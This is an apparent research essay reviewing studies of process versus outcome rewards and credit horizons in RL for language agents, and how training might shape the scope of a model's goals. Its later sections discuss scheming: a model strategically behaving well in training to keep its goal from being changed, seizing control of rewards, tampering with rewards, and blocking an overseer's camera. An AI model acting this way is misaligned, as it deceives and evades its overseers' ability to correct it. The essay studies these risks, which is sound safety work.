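In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) report a result that favours checking the process. They trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. To make each problem, a program draws up a graph of which quantities depend on which and turns it into a story about, say, the animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The models learned problems with 2 to 10 operations in pre-training and practised on 11 to 14 in reinforcement learning, and the hardest tests had 15 to 20.

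Because the true graph is known, a program can check every step of a solution. It tests whether the model used the right quantities and calculated the right values. The researchers mixed the resulting process score with the usual reward for a correct answer:

R = α·R_outcome + (1 − α)·R_process

Adding process checks raised first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4–5%. Models trained with these checks also made fewer structural errors in their reasoning. Among the mixtures, a weight of 0.8 on the process gave the best balance. A strict version, which rewards a correct answer only if every step is right, brought further improvement.

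The strict version gives reward less often than an ordinary outcome reward does, because it gives nothing for partial progress and withholds reward from every correct answer that rests on a faulty step. More frequent reward therefore cannot explain its success. Its advantage more likely comes from no longer reinforcing shortcuts that happen to work on problems with 11 to 14 operations but fail on longer ones.

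The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the test counts a solution as correct only if all its steps are right, which is also what the process reward trains. A model trained on outcomes could reach as many correct final answers and still score lower. The choice of practice problems also made a large difference in these experiments. When the problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts by up to 42%. This measure is more lenient than success at the first attempt, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

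Here too, the process score and the outcome score are combined into one number for the whole solution, so an early step gets credit for the correctness of every later step.

### Household tasks outside the training set

In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text, and rewarded it while it worked on each task. The model carries out household tasks in one benchmark, EB-ALFRED, through actions such as finding a towel, and moves a robot arm in another, EB-Manipulation. The researchers trained it on three kinds of task from each benchmark and held back two other kinds, which test common sense and spatial awareness.

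The model earns one reward for completing the task and another the first time it reaches each subgoal. A third reward shapes its behaviour, which in the household tasks means penalizing actions that the simulator cannot execute, such as picking up an object while already holding one. Adding the subgoal and behaviour rewards to the success reward raised performance on unseen kinds of household task from 46% to 60%. For the robot arm, the gain was only 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the household tasks being longer. Either extra reward alone helped much less than both together.

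The model already solved 47% of the unseen household tasks before any reinforcement learning, so training on success alone did not improve transfer here. Starting from the same model, two earlier methods without process rewards, RL4VLM and VAGEN, raised success on the familiar kinds of household task from 62% to about 66% but lowered it on the unseen kinds to 30% and 33%. These methods differ from ERA in other ways too, so the comparison within ERA is the cleaner test of the reward.

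The transfer is also narrower than in TravelPlanner, because the unseen tasks use the same simulators and actions as the training tasks. Preparation before reinforcement learning mattered even more than the reward. A model prepared only with raw example runs finished at 36% on the unseen household tasks, while one prepared with examples that included written reasoning and with exercises about the environment reached 60%.

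Although ERA pays rewards turn by turn, its credit horizon does not shrink to a turn. The advantage has the form

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) is a critic's estimate of the reward still to come at turn t, and λ is a second factor that reduces the weight of later terms. The reward for a subgoal reached at turn 12 counts directly toward the credit for turn 4, with weight γ⁸λ⁸. It can also affect that credit through the critic. Once the critic has learned to predict the subgoal's reward, its estimate rises as soon as turn 4 makes the subgoal more likely. The success-only version used the same formula. The dense rewards changed which rewards the agent received and when, but earlier turns could still get credit for rewards at the end of the run.

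In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the rewards the same and changed the unit of credit. Estimating one value per turn instead of one per token raised success on unseen tasks from 48% to 60% in the household and from 35.4% to 43.8% with the robot arm. They say this is because meaningful values are hard to learn for single tokens. Estimating values per turn may also have extended direct credit from later rewards further back. Suppose γλ is 0.99 and a turn has 160 tokens, about the average in the household examples with written reasoning. A reward one turn later then keeps 99% of its direct weight if the factor applies once per turn, but only 20% if it applies at every token. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

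### More correct answers, less valid reasoning

Process rewards had their largest accuracy advantage in the smallest model that began as an ordinary language model. Palandye and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A program compared each calculation in the model's solution with those in a reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The researchers tried different weights between 0 and 1 for this reward and gave the remaining weight to the final answer.

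| Weight of the process reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |

The accuracy figures cover 1,319 test problems, and the other two columns cover 45. In one problem, someone needs crepe paper to go around a 20-by-15-foot area. The outcome-trained model multiplied the sides and answered 300 square feet, while the process-trained model calculated the perimeter, 70 feet.

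The detailed results contradict the abstract's further claim that process-only training produces more valid reasoning and solutions of a more suitable length. About 10 of 45 process-trained solutions were valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training, and their lengths were furthest from the reference. The language model GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the process-trained solutions. The process reward checks calculations one at a time, so a solution can earn it without forming a coherent argument. Adding a small weight on the final answer fixed most of these problems but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

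Giving the process reward a weight of 0.1 led to lower accuracy than leaving it out, and Palandye and colleagues suspect that the process and outcome rewards conflicted. This is rather puzzling because of how GRPO works. When all five attempts at a problem fail, the outcome reward provides no learning signal. The process scores can still differ, and GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which gives them full influence however small their weight. A small process reward should therefore help on the problems where outcome-only training is stuck. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the lower accuracy, and the paper gives only one accuracy figure per setting.

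The process reward also had the advantage of using intermediate results from the reference solution, which the outcome reward did not use. In GSM8K the last calculation usually gives the answer, so the "process-only" reward also covers much of the outcome. The ten-point gap shows that the extra information helped a small model. It is not evidence about the effect of a shorter credit horizon, because the share of matching steps is a single score for the whole solution.

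In formal mathematics, combining the two kinds of reward has also worked best. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify individual tactics, the commands that advance a proof. The model improved slowly and levelled off early when rewarded only for complete proofs. Rewarding only tactics made it settle too soon on a mediocre policy, which the paper attributes to the lack of a global objective. Lean's checks are reliable, so this failure probably didn't come from gaming a faulty grader.

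### How much data outcome feedback needs

These experiments depend on particular algorithms, so an advantage for step rewards might only mean that current algorithms use outcomes badly. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether outcome feedback is harder to learn from in principle. They consider a fixed set of trajectories produced by one policy. The learner sees the true reward of every step under process supervision, but only the total for the trajectory under outcome supervision.

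Their method turns totals into step rewards. The learner picks the reward function, from a set of candidates, whose step rewards add up closest to the recorded totals. It uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and can then run any algorithm designed for process supervision.

The chosen function could overrate the first half of a run, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the total right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm if different runs pass through the same states. Suppose two runs reach the same state by different routes, and the function overrates one route more than the other. What happens after that state does not depend on the route, so the same continuations follow both. An error in a continuation cannot cancel two different errors, so some totals will be wrong. A function that fits all the totals can therefore contain only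 errors that cancel whichever route a policy takes.

Their Theorem 1 puts a limit on the remaining error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between a policy's true expected reward and the learner's estimate is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

H is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories and |R| the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If the new policy does something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

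Earlier analyses of outcome feedback used the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose a task has ten turns with two possible actions each. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first action. If the state records only the turn number, the new policy takes each action twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the old policy took the first action on all ten turns in only one of 1,024 runs on average, so the ratio for trajectories is 1,024. The theorem uses C instead of the trajectory ratio. Process supervision depends on C too, and Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. Those factors can still be large, since the learner would need 1,000 times as many trajectories to keep the limit in Theorem 1 the same for a task ten times as long.

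For language models, this advantage mostly disappears. A language model's state is normally its whole context, including its own output. In the ten-turn example, the state at the last turn then includes the nine earlier choices, so C also rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a training method based on preferences between answers. They write that if each token becomes part of the next state, coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about long agent runs, where two transcripts are hardly ever identical. This does not prove that process supervision is better, because its own guarantees depend on the same ratio.

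The theorem also covers only a narrow kind of process supervision, in which the step rewards are parts of the total and so contain no other standard of good work. In the revenue task, where only a correct final total is rewarded, the true step rewards are nine zeros followed by the outcome, so process and outcome data would be the same. If a grader knows that the agent should look up the column names before adding up the sales, the grader supplies information from outside the outcome, as the reference solutions in GSM8K did. The theorem does not rule out a benefit from this extra information.

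A second result in the same paper concerns step scores that come from outcomes. For any policy π and any second policy μ, the expected rewards J satisfy

J(π) = J(μ) + E[ A_μ(1) + A_μ(2) + … + A_μ(H) ]

The A_μ terms are the advantages that Setlur and colleagues used as measures of progress. J(μ) does not depend on π, so a policy that maximizes the sum of these scores also maximizes the original reward. Scores based on Q_μ lack this property because each one already includes later rewards. Their sum counts a late reward many times, and the policy that maximizes it can be a poor one. The equivalence for A_μ requires the sum over the whole run. If the algorithm credits each step only with its own score, the policy learns to take the step that would be best if μ chose all the later steps, which may not be the step that maximizes the original reward.

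### When step rewards are provably necessary

In practice, reinforcement learning agents keep producing new attempts, so they must also decide what to try. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and again found outcome feedback almost as good as step feedback under a coverage condition. Their algorithm needs roughly H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards. It has to learn the reward function and the value of each state together, because an agent that learns the reward function first and explores afterwards can get stuck where it gathers no useful data and, in the worst case, never find a good policy.

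They also constructed a class of two-step tasks in which outcome feedback is impractical. The learner knows how its actions change the state but doesn't know the reward function, which has d parameters. The number of attempts it needs grows roughly with d² if it sees the two rewards separately, but exponentially with d if it sees only their sum. Learning from the sum is as hard as a known search problem in which nearly all attempts return the same uninformative reward.

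This does not contradict the favourable result, because the exponential class has no useful limit on coverage. It does show that difficulty can arise even in two-step tasks, because the sum of two rewards can hide information that the individual rewards would provide. It is an open question how often real agent tasks resemble this construction, and the algorithms in both papers differ greatly from those developers use.

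The need for step rewards can also depend on the algorithm. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies Q-learning, which trains a model to predict the value of each action, on finding paths through a network. If the only reward is for a valid complete path, the learned values for a given destination can become the same everywhere, so they no longer guide the choice of the next node. Rewards based on a check of each move prevent this. The paper treats this problem as separate from policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, so the finding is not an argument against outcome-only GRPO.

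### What the researchers varied

Outcome-only training probably lowers labelling costs and, where a program can check the answer, resists crude gaming. In these experiments, it has no general advantage in accuracy or transfer. But process rewards did not succeed by shortening the credit horizon either, as the table shows. Only the comparison of value estimates in ERA may have changed how far back later rewards are credited, and it was designed for a different purpose.

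| Comparison | What "better" meant | Reward detail | Timing of reward | Grader | Credit horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, four rewards | Accuracy on trips, transfer to questions | Varied | End of run | Same checks throughout | Whole run |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue, process checks | Accuracy on longer problems, with every step valid | Varied | End of solution | Step checks added | Whole solution |
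| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, extra rewards | Transfer to unseen kinds of task | Varied | Varied | Subgoal and behaviour checks added | To the end of the run, with possible fading |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, value per turn or per token | Transfer to unseen kinds of task | Same | Same | Same | Later rewards may fade faster with values per token |
| Palandye and colleagues, process weights | Accuracy, validity of reasoning | Varied | End of solution | Comparison with reference steps added | Whole solution |
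| Jia and colleagues, theorem for a fixed dataset | Sample efficiency | Total or its parts | End or every step | Same true reward | Whole run |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues, theorems for new attempts | Sample efficiency | Total or its parts | End or every step | Same true reward | Whole run |

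## From a short credit horizon to a short-range goal

The last claim in the chain is that if a developer shortens the credit horizon, so that each step gets credit only for its own score, the policy will acquire goals of narrower scope. The comparisons of outcome and process rewards can't test this claim, because nearly all of them left the credit horizon unchanged.

### The span that training puts pressure on

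In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time that training directly pressures a model to care about. It extends to the last consequence of an action that affects the update. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural unit that engineers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but consequences that come after the intuitive episode can still affect the update.

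In the revenue task, the ten turns are the intuitive episode. Outcome-only GRPO makes them the incentivized episode as well, because the total at turn 10 changes the update to turn 1. Step-only credit can shrink the incentivized episode to a single turn, but only under four conditions:

- The step's score uses nothing that happens later. Labels from sampled continuations break this condition, and so does credit for a search that depends on which pages the agent opens afterwards.
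- No other term brings later rewards back in, as the outcome term does in DM-PRM.
- The update rule does not confuse a good choice with good circumstances, which some algorithms do even with a discount factor of zero.
- Developers do not choose between trained models by their results over a longer span.

Forecasts are a borderline case for Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode, which counts only consequences that occur and then affect the update. MONA's approval at turn 5 may depend on a prediction about turn 10, but turn 10 itself doesn't affect the update, so the incentivized episode is still one turn. Yet a perfect forecaster would produce the same updates as an overseer who waited for the result. The definition also covers only the consequences that create the training pressure, not every goal that this pressure favours. If a long-range goal reliably leads to high scores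 within the turn, training favours that goal even though nothing after the turn affects the update.

Even strict step-only credit doesn't train each turn in isolation, because a language model computes internal values at every token and reuses them when it writes later tokens. When training improves an action at turn 8, it also adjusts how the model processes the text of turn 3. This doesn't reinforce what the agent did at turn 3, but it can teach the model to prepare information there for later use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching and shows that a model can learn it on artificial data. In ordinary language, most of what looked like pre-caching seemed to occur simply because information useful for the next token also helps with later ones. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but it is a way of computing and not a goal.

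### Losing 0.2 now to gain 0.5 later

A trade between segments gives a simple test of whether training penalizes a long-range goal. Suppose each turn is its own segment, and an action lowers the current turn's score by 0.2 but raises the next turn's by 0.5. The table shows how this action and three related ones change the credit for the current turn.

| Effect of the action | Step-only credit | Reward-to-go, γ = 1 |
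|---|---|---|
| 0.2 less now, 0.5 more later | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 more now, 0.5 less later | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| No change now, 0.5 more later | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 less now, 0.5 more later, and the overseer adds the expected gain to the current score | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Step-only credit makes the trade less likely, while reward-to-go makes it more likely. A discount changes the reward-to-go result only if the gain is far away. With a factor of 0.9 per turn, reward-to-go still makes the trade more likely when the gain comes eight turns later, but not nine.

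The third row matters most for safety. Under step-only credit, an action that helps later without changing the current score is neither rewarded nor penalized, so training does not discourage a policy from pursuing a distant goal in this way. In the last row, a far-sighted overseer's approval turns the penalty into a reward. The trade therefore tests for a long-range goal only if it lowers the agent's total current score, including the approval.

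In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built such a trade into a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. They trained agents using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of zero, and the agents almost always learned to defect. The reward in a round that follows cooperation is 1 higher whatever the agent does in that round, so this bonus cancels out of the average update and leaves only the 0.5 advantage of defecting.

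Q-learning gave a different result with the same discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds, so a discount factor of zero was not enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour. The agents acted at random a tenth of the time, so they took their preferred action in 95% of rounds. An agent that prefers to defect then earns an average of −0.45 when it defects, mostly because it usually defected in the previous round too. An agent that prefers to cooperate earns an average of −0.05 when it cooperates. As the agent's preference shifts during training, its estimates of the two actions' values mix rewards from both situations, and cooperating can look about as good as defecting. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so this problem is less of a concern for language-model agents.

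### Why short credit might narrow goals

The most direct argument is that training penalizes long-range goals whenever pursuing them reduces immediate reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It instead writes a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. Training would penalize the letter. Developers can also test for such goals by offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more later, then train it not to accept. Step-only credit creates more occasions for this kind of penalty, because giving up immediate reward for a later gain at any of the nine boundaries between turns in the revenue task now lowers the agent's credit.

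Some evidence already suggests that the penalty changes behaviour. In the MONA gridworld, an agent that had always blocked the camera stopped doing so when trained with a short credit horizon. But the researchers observed this on the board where the agent trained, so the result doesn't show what it would do elsewhere.

A second argument is that longer episodes give models practice at thinking ahead. Carlsmith suspects that models trained on them are somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend past the episode, because they get used to reasoning about distant consequences, predict them better, and may think more about the things a long-range goal could attach to. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year would more readily go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, though he can't justify it. The practice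 argument supports short credit only if the grader is local, because a model whose overseer rewards it for steps expected to help next year still gets plenty of practice at thinking about next year.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a more specific reason. Some models may come to want whatever gets their behaviour reinforced, which could be any of several things. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the whole run to score well, while a return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action. With a single reward at the end, both behave identically because every action's return equals that reward. They differ once steps have separate scores. If an action would lose 0.2 now but gain 0.5 later, a model that cares about the run takes it and a model that cares about the current action declines. Crediting each step only with its own score reinforces declining. Redwood Research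 concludes that MONA favours return-on-the-action seekers over reward-on-the-episode seekers, but could also produce a model with a mix of other motives.

A model that cares only about its current action might be safer because it could hardly seize control of anything in one action. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring. Once the model gained control of the rewards, it could retroactively reward the earlier actions that had helped, while giving up almost nothing. Even a slight inclination to do so might be enough to motivate the model to take those earlier actions.

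A model whose goal is to get credit for its current action is short-sighted only as long as it believes that this credit depends on near-term results. Redwood Research points out that a developer could later set the approval to zero and tell the model that each action now earns the final reward. The model would then work towards results at the end of the run, even though its goal had not changed.

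### What a model brings from pretraining

Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about plans that take years. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how models could come to care about results beyond their training episode, lists the simulation of people as one possibility. A model that plays a business leader for long enough will act on that leader's long-term ambitions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay sceptical of the case for scheming, makes the compatible point that if the training data show agents pursuing goals, a model that imitates the data well will behave in ways that one can usefully describe as pursuing similar goals.

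Step-only credit changes behaviour that serves long-term aims only where that behaviour lowers a score. Suppose a model has learned from human programmers to write code that will still be easy to maintain next year. A verifier that checks only whether each tool call runs will never penalize this, so the tendency can survive any amount of short-credit training. The same holds for undesirable long-term aims, as long as acting on them doesn't lower the score within the turn.

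### Approval that looks ahead

Training with a short credit horizon can even create a long-range goal. Suppose a company wants a model that maximizes its profit over the next year. It can't run thousands of year-long episodes, so it rewards each short piece of work according to how much an assessor expects it to add to the year's profit. According to Carlsmith, the model may learn either to please the assessor or to care about the profit itself. If the assessor is perceptive and hard to manipulate, a model that cares about profit could score at least as well, much as an employee may do better in performance reviews by focusing on the business than on the boss.

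Such training may not single out the goal the company had in mind. An assessor may correctly foresee that a plan will make the company successful in three years without noticing that it will also harm many other people. Someone who waited three years could see the harm. Carlsmith therefore thinks that rewarding forecasts could make it easier to instil the wrong long-term goal by accident.

In his 2020 post against myopic training (training with a discount factor of zero), Richard Ngo argued that it doesn't inherently prevent long-term planning. *Non-myopia stories* gives an example based on his argument. A coding agent adds one feature per episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent can do well by simulating the company's growth and choosing the features that would increase it most. Training then reinforces planning months ahead, even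 though each reward arrives immediately.

Ngo's argument also has a mathematical form. Let M(s, a) be any score that an overseer gives to action a in state s. There is then an ordinary reward for which M is the best achievable long-run return:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose an overseer gives 0.6 for printing the column names and would give 0.9 for the best action after that. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for printing the names is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. An agent with long credit accepts this loss because it can expect 0.9 from then on, for a total of 0.6, the same as the overseer's score. The best behaviour is therefore the same under short credit with M as under long credit with R, and planning ahead helps equally in both.

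This is a strong argument that short credit doesn't stop a model from learning to plan, but a weaker one about goals, because a model can forecast turn 10 purely to earn approval at turn 5. Identifying the model's goal would require separating approval from the result, for instance by having an overseer approve a step that would obviously ruin the final total. A model whose goal is approval would take the step, while one whose goal is the correct total would hesitate. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't tamper with its rewards. If it can, long credit, unlike short credit, gives it a reason to seek out situations where tampering is possible.

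Plans can also pass from one turn to the next through the text. An agent may earn approval at turn 1 for writing a sensible ten-step plan and at each later turn for carrying out the next step. No credit passes between turns, yet the agent learns to write long plans and follow them.

### Habits that carry on past the boundary

When segments contain several turns, a model learns to value later rewards within each segment, and it may keep doing so across segment boundaries. Suppose segments are five turns long, and rewards inside a segment lose 10% of their weight per turn of delay. The model could learn the general rule that a reward next turn is worth 0.9 of a reward now. It would then accept our trade, since 0.9 × 0.5 is more than 0.2.

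In four of the five turns, the gain falls inside the segment and the trade gets a credit of +0.25. In the fifth, the gain falls outside and the credit is −0.2. If the trade is equally likely at every turn, its average credit is +0.16. A model therefore learns to make the trade everywhere, including across the boundary, unless it can tell where segments end and learn to stop there. With single-turn segments this problem disappears, because every trade crosses a boundary and gets a credit of −0.2.

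A model could also learn a goal with no time limit. Carlsmith considers it natural for a model to learn "solve the math problem I've been given" without adding that the solution matters only for the next five minutes. *Non-myopia stories* describes an imaginary stamp collector for which "maximize stamps indefinitely" would be a simpler goal than one that expires at 11:59 pm. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. Evidence that the goal is likely would have to come from how neural networks generalize.

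Even if a model learns a limit on how far ahead its goal extends, that limit may be in tokens, clicks or simulated steps rather than hours or days, as Carlsmith points out. A limit of 100 clicks could last a minute in training and a week with a user who replies slowly. Step-only credit has the same weakness, because a single turn can start a process that runs for days.

### Selection between trained models

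A short credit horizon in each update does not help much if developers then select models by their long-run results. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many agents at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the copies' training settings. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and learned with a discount factor of zero. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating. An agent that has just cooperated earns more in the round used for selection, so its copies spread.

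In a simulated news service, selecting recommendation models for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also changed the users more. The models could also become accurate by making users easier to predict, and the selection seems to have favoured this.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The next agent gets the benefit of any sacrifice, so agents that cooperate gain no advantage over the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news service.

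A developer who trains eight versions of an agent with step-only credit and releases the one that completes the most ten-turn tasks is also selecting for long-run results. This selection pressure is much weaker than in population-based training. Picking one model out of eight conveys at most three bits, and *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether such choices add up enough to change a model's goals. They could if developers repeat them over many training runs and build each new model on the last one selected.

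### A model that declines the trade on purpose

In all these routes, training can still penalize a long-range goal when it conflicts with the current score, but a model that understands its situation can avoid the penalty. Suppose its goal extends far beyond the segment, and it can lose 0.2 now to gain 0.5 later, for a net gain of 0.3. The resulting update would make such choices less likely and might weaken the goal behind them. If the model values keeping its goal at 100, and accepting raises the risk of losing it by one percentage point, the expected loss of 1 outweighs the gain of 0.3. The model therefore declines, and the update is the same as for a model that cares only about the current turn.

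This is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about training against long-range goals before a model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, it might decline the gold-coin trade as part of a strategy. Making segments shorter does not help, because a model following that strategy would behave well in every segment.

Training might even create a long-range goal. The stamp collector in *Non-myopia stories* wants only blue stamps but earns reward for stamps of every colour, so it scores badly. If it cared about collecting blue stamps indefinitely into the future, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training to keep its goal from being changed. This would raise its score immediately, so training would favour the longer goal even with a short credit horizon.

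It is less clear that training could lead to such a goal. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that extending a goal slightly would produce any strategic behaviour to reward. He compares it to trying to turn someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into a person who cares most about the distant future by making tiny adjustments to his brain. But he does not rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in such large systems are unreliable.

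Redwood Research adds that a scheming model needs reasoning that connects good scores with its later aims. If training never requires this reasoning, the model may lose it and come to want good scores for their own sake. But a short-range goal may not last after deployment. A model that mostly wants reward now but also has a weak long-term aim may, on reflection, come to favour the long-term aim, since wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it keeps wanting that.

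### What the scope of a goal is

Whether a model that always declines the trade has a long-range goal depends partly on what a goal is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* distinguishes goal realists from goal reductionists. Realists think a goal is something inside the model that explains its behaviour. Reductionists think talk of goals is a way of summarizing behaviour, and that the model consists of many habits that different situations activate.

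A realist treats scope as a property of an internal representation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntax of such representations from their semantics, roughly their form from what they are about. This distinction is useful here because a goal can concern only the present even if its form includes no time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

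A realist would therefore look inside the model. Researchers could search for internal activity that tracks the expected result at turn 10, alter it, and see whether the action at turn 5 changes. If it does, the model uses its forecast of the result to choose the action. They would then have to alter the expected approval separately to find out whether the model uses the forecast for the sake of the result or only to predict its score.

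A reductionist would measure scope by offering many trades with different losses, gains and delays. If a policy accepts a loss of 0.2 for a gain of 0.5 when the gain comes within three turns, but not when it comes after ten, its scope in that situation is between three and ten turns. Scope could be longer in coding tasks than in shopping tasks, and there would be no single true value behind the two measurements.

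*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues for the second view with an imaginary hospital system. A language model proposes plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but giving it more plans to choose from would not make it blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. It would more likely pick a plan that exploits the classifier's errors, such as one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Likewise, researchers who found a representation of long-term reward inside a model would have to show that it governs the model's behavior.

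The strategic model is the hardest case for a reductionist. In training it declines every trade, so it produces the same measurements as a model with short-range goals. The two would behave differently only if the strategic model believed its choice could not lead to retraining, and researchers would have to create that belief. Redwood Research discusses a related method, the honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside a sealed environment, but warns that the model may not believe them.

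Either measurement could also come too early. Carlsmith thinks a model may have only a tangle of habits and impulses for much of its training, and settle on a coherent long-range goal when it later reflects on what it wants. Until then, there may be no definite scope to measure on either view.

### What experiments have measured

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same model once with a short credit horizon and once with a long one, and then compared the scope of the resulting goals or how readily the two models make sacrifices across segments in situations outside their training. The closest work is in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn from its earlier attempts at a task.

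In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three consecutive attempts at each task. Their method, LaMer, credits an action with rewards from later attempts, which lose 40% of their weight per attempt by default. This can make it worthwhile to risk losing the first attempt in order to learn something useful for the next. For example, a cautious player of the puzzle game Minesweeper might win 30% of first attempts and 30% of second ones, while a player who explores wins only 20% of first attempts but learns enough to win 70% of second ones. If credit stops after one attempt, the cautious player has the higher expected reward, 0.30 to 0.20. A second attempt takes place only if the first one fails, so under LaMer the expected reward over both attempts is 0.54 for the player who explores and 0.43 for the cautious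 one.

LaMer raised success rates by 11 points on the box-pushing game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop, compared with training on single attempts. These figures measure performance, not goals. Besides having a longer credit horizon, LaMer's agents also practised reading and reflecting on their earlier attempts, while the others trained on independent ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option that goes further by removing the reward from selected exploratory attempts, so that a search agent gives more weight to later gains than to immediate feedback.

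Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, isolated the credit horizon more cleanly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a form of Q-learning on two kinds of repeated game. In the first, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In the second, it crossed a small grid with holes and earned more for reaching the goal sooner. Each set of machines or grid stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, so what the agent learned early could help it later. The researchers then set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that rewards from later episodes no longer counted.

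On the slot machines, the agent kept exploring and scored about as well as before. On the grids, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Credit across episodes therefore helped in the longer game, but a short credit horizon did not eliminate behaviour that looks like an investment in the future.

The researchers attribute the exploration to something like Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best one. When an agent knows little, its choices vary and it gathers information as a side effect. As it learns more, it settles on one machine. An agent can do this without caring about later episodes, so a test of goal scope that counted exploration as a sacrifice would overestimate how far ahead such an agent's goals extend. To avoid this, the test would have to use trades in which the agent already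 knows what it will lose now and gain later.

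## How long a segment to credit, and what it costs

Experiments have not yet shown how the credit horizon affects the scope of a model's goals, but anyone who trains an agent has to choose a horizon. It can be a single step or the whole run, but developers can also give later rewards less weight, count them for only a few turns, or divide a run into segments of several turns. If they stop counting a later reward, they have to replace it with a forecast, or the agent will neglect steps whose benefits come late.

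### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this exchange into a dial. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. A mixing value λ between 0 and 1 then changes both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)·γ·E[ h(s′) ]

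new discount = λ·γ

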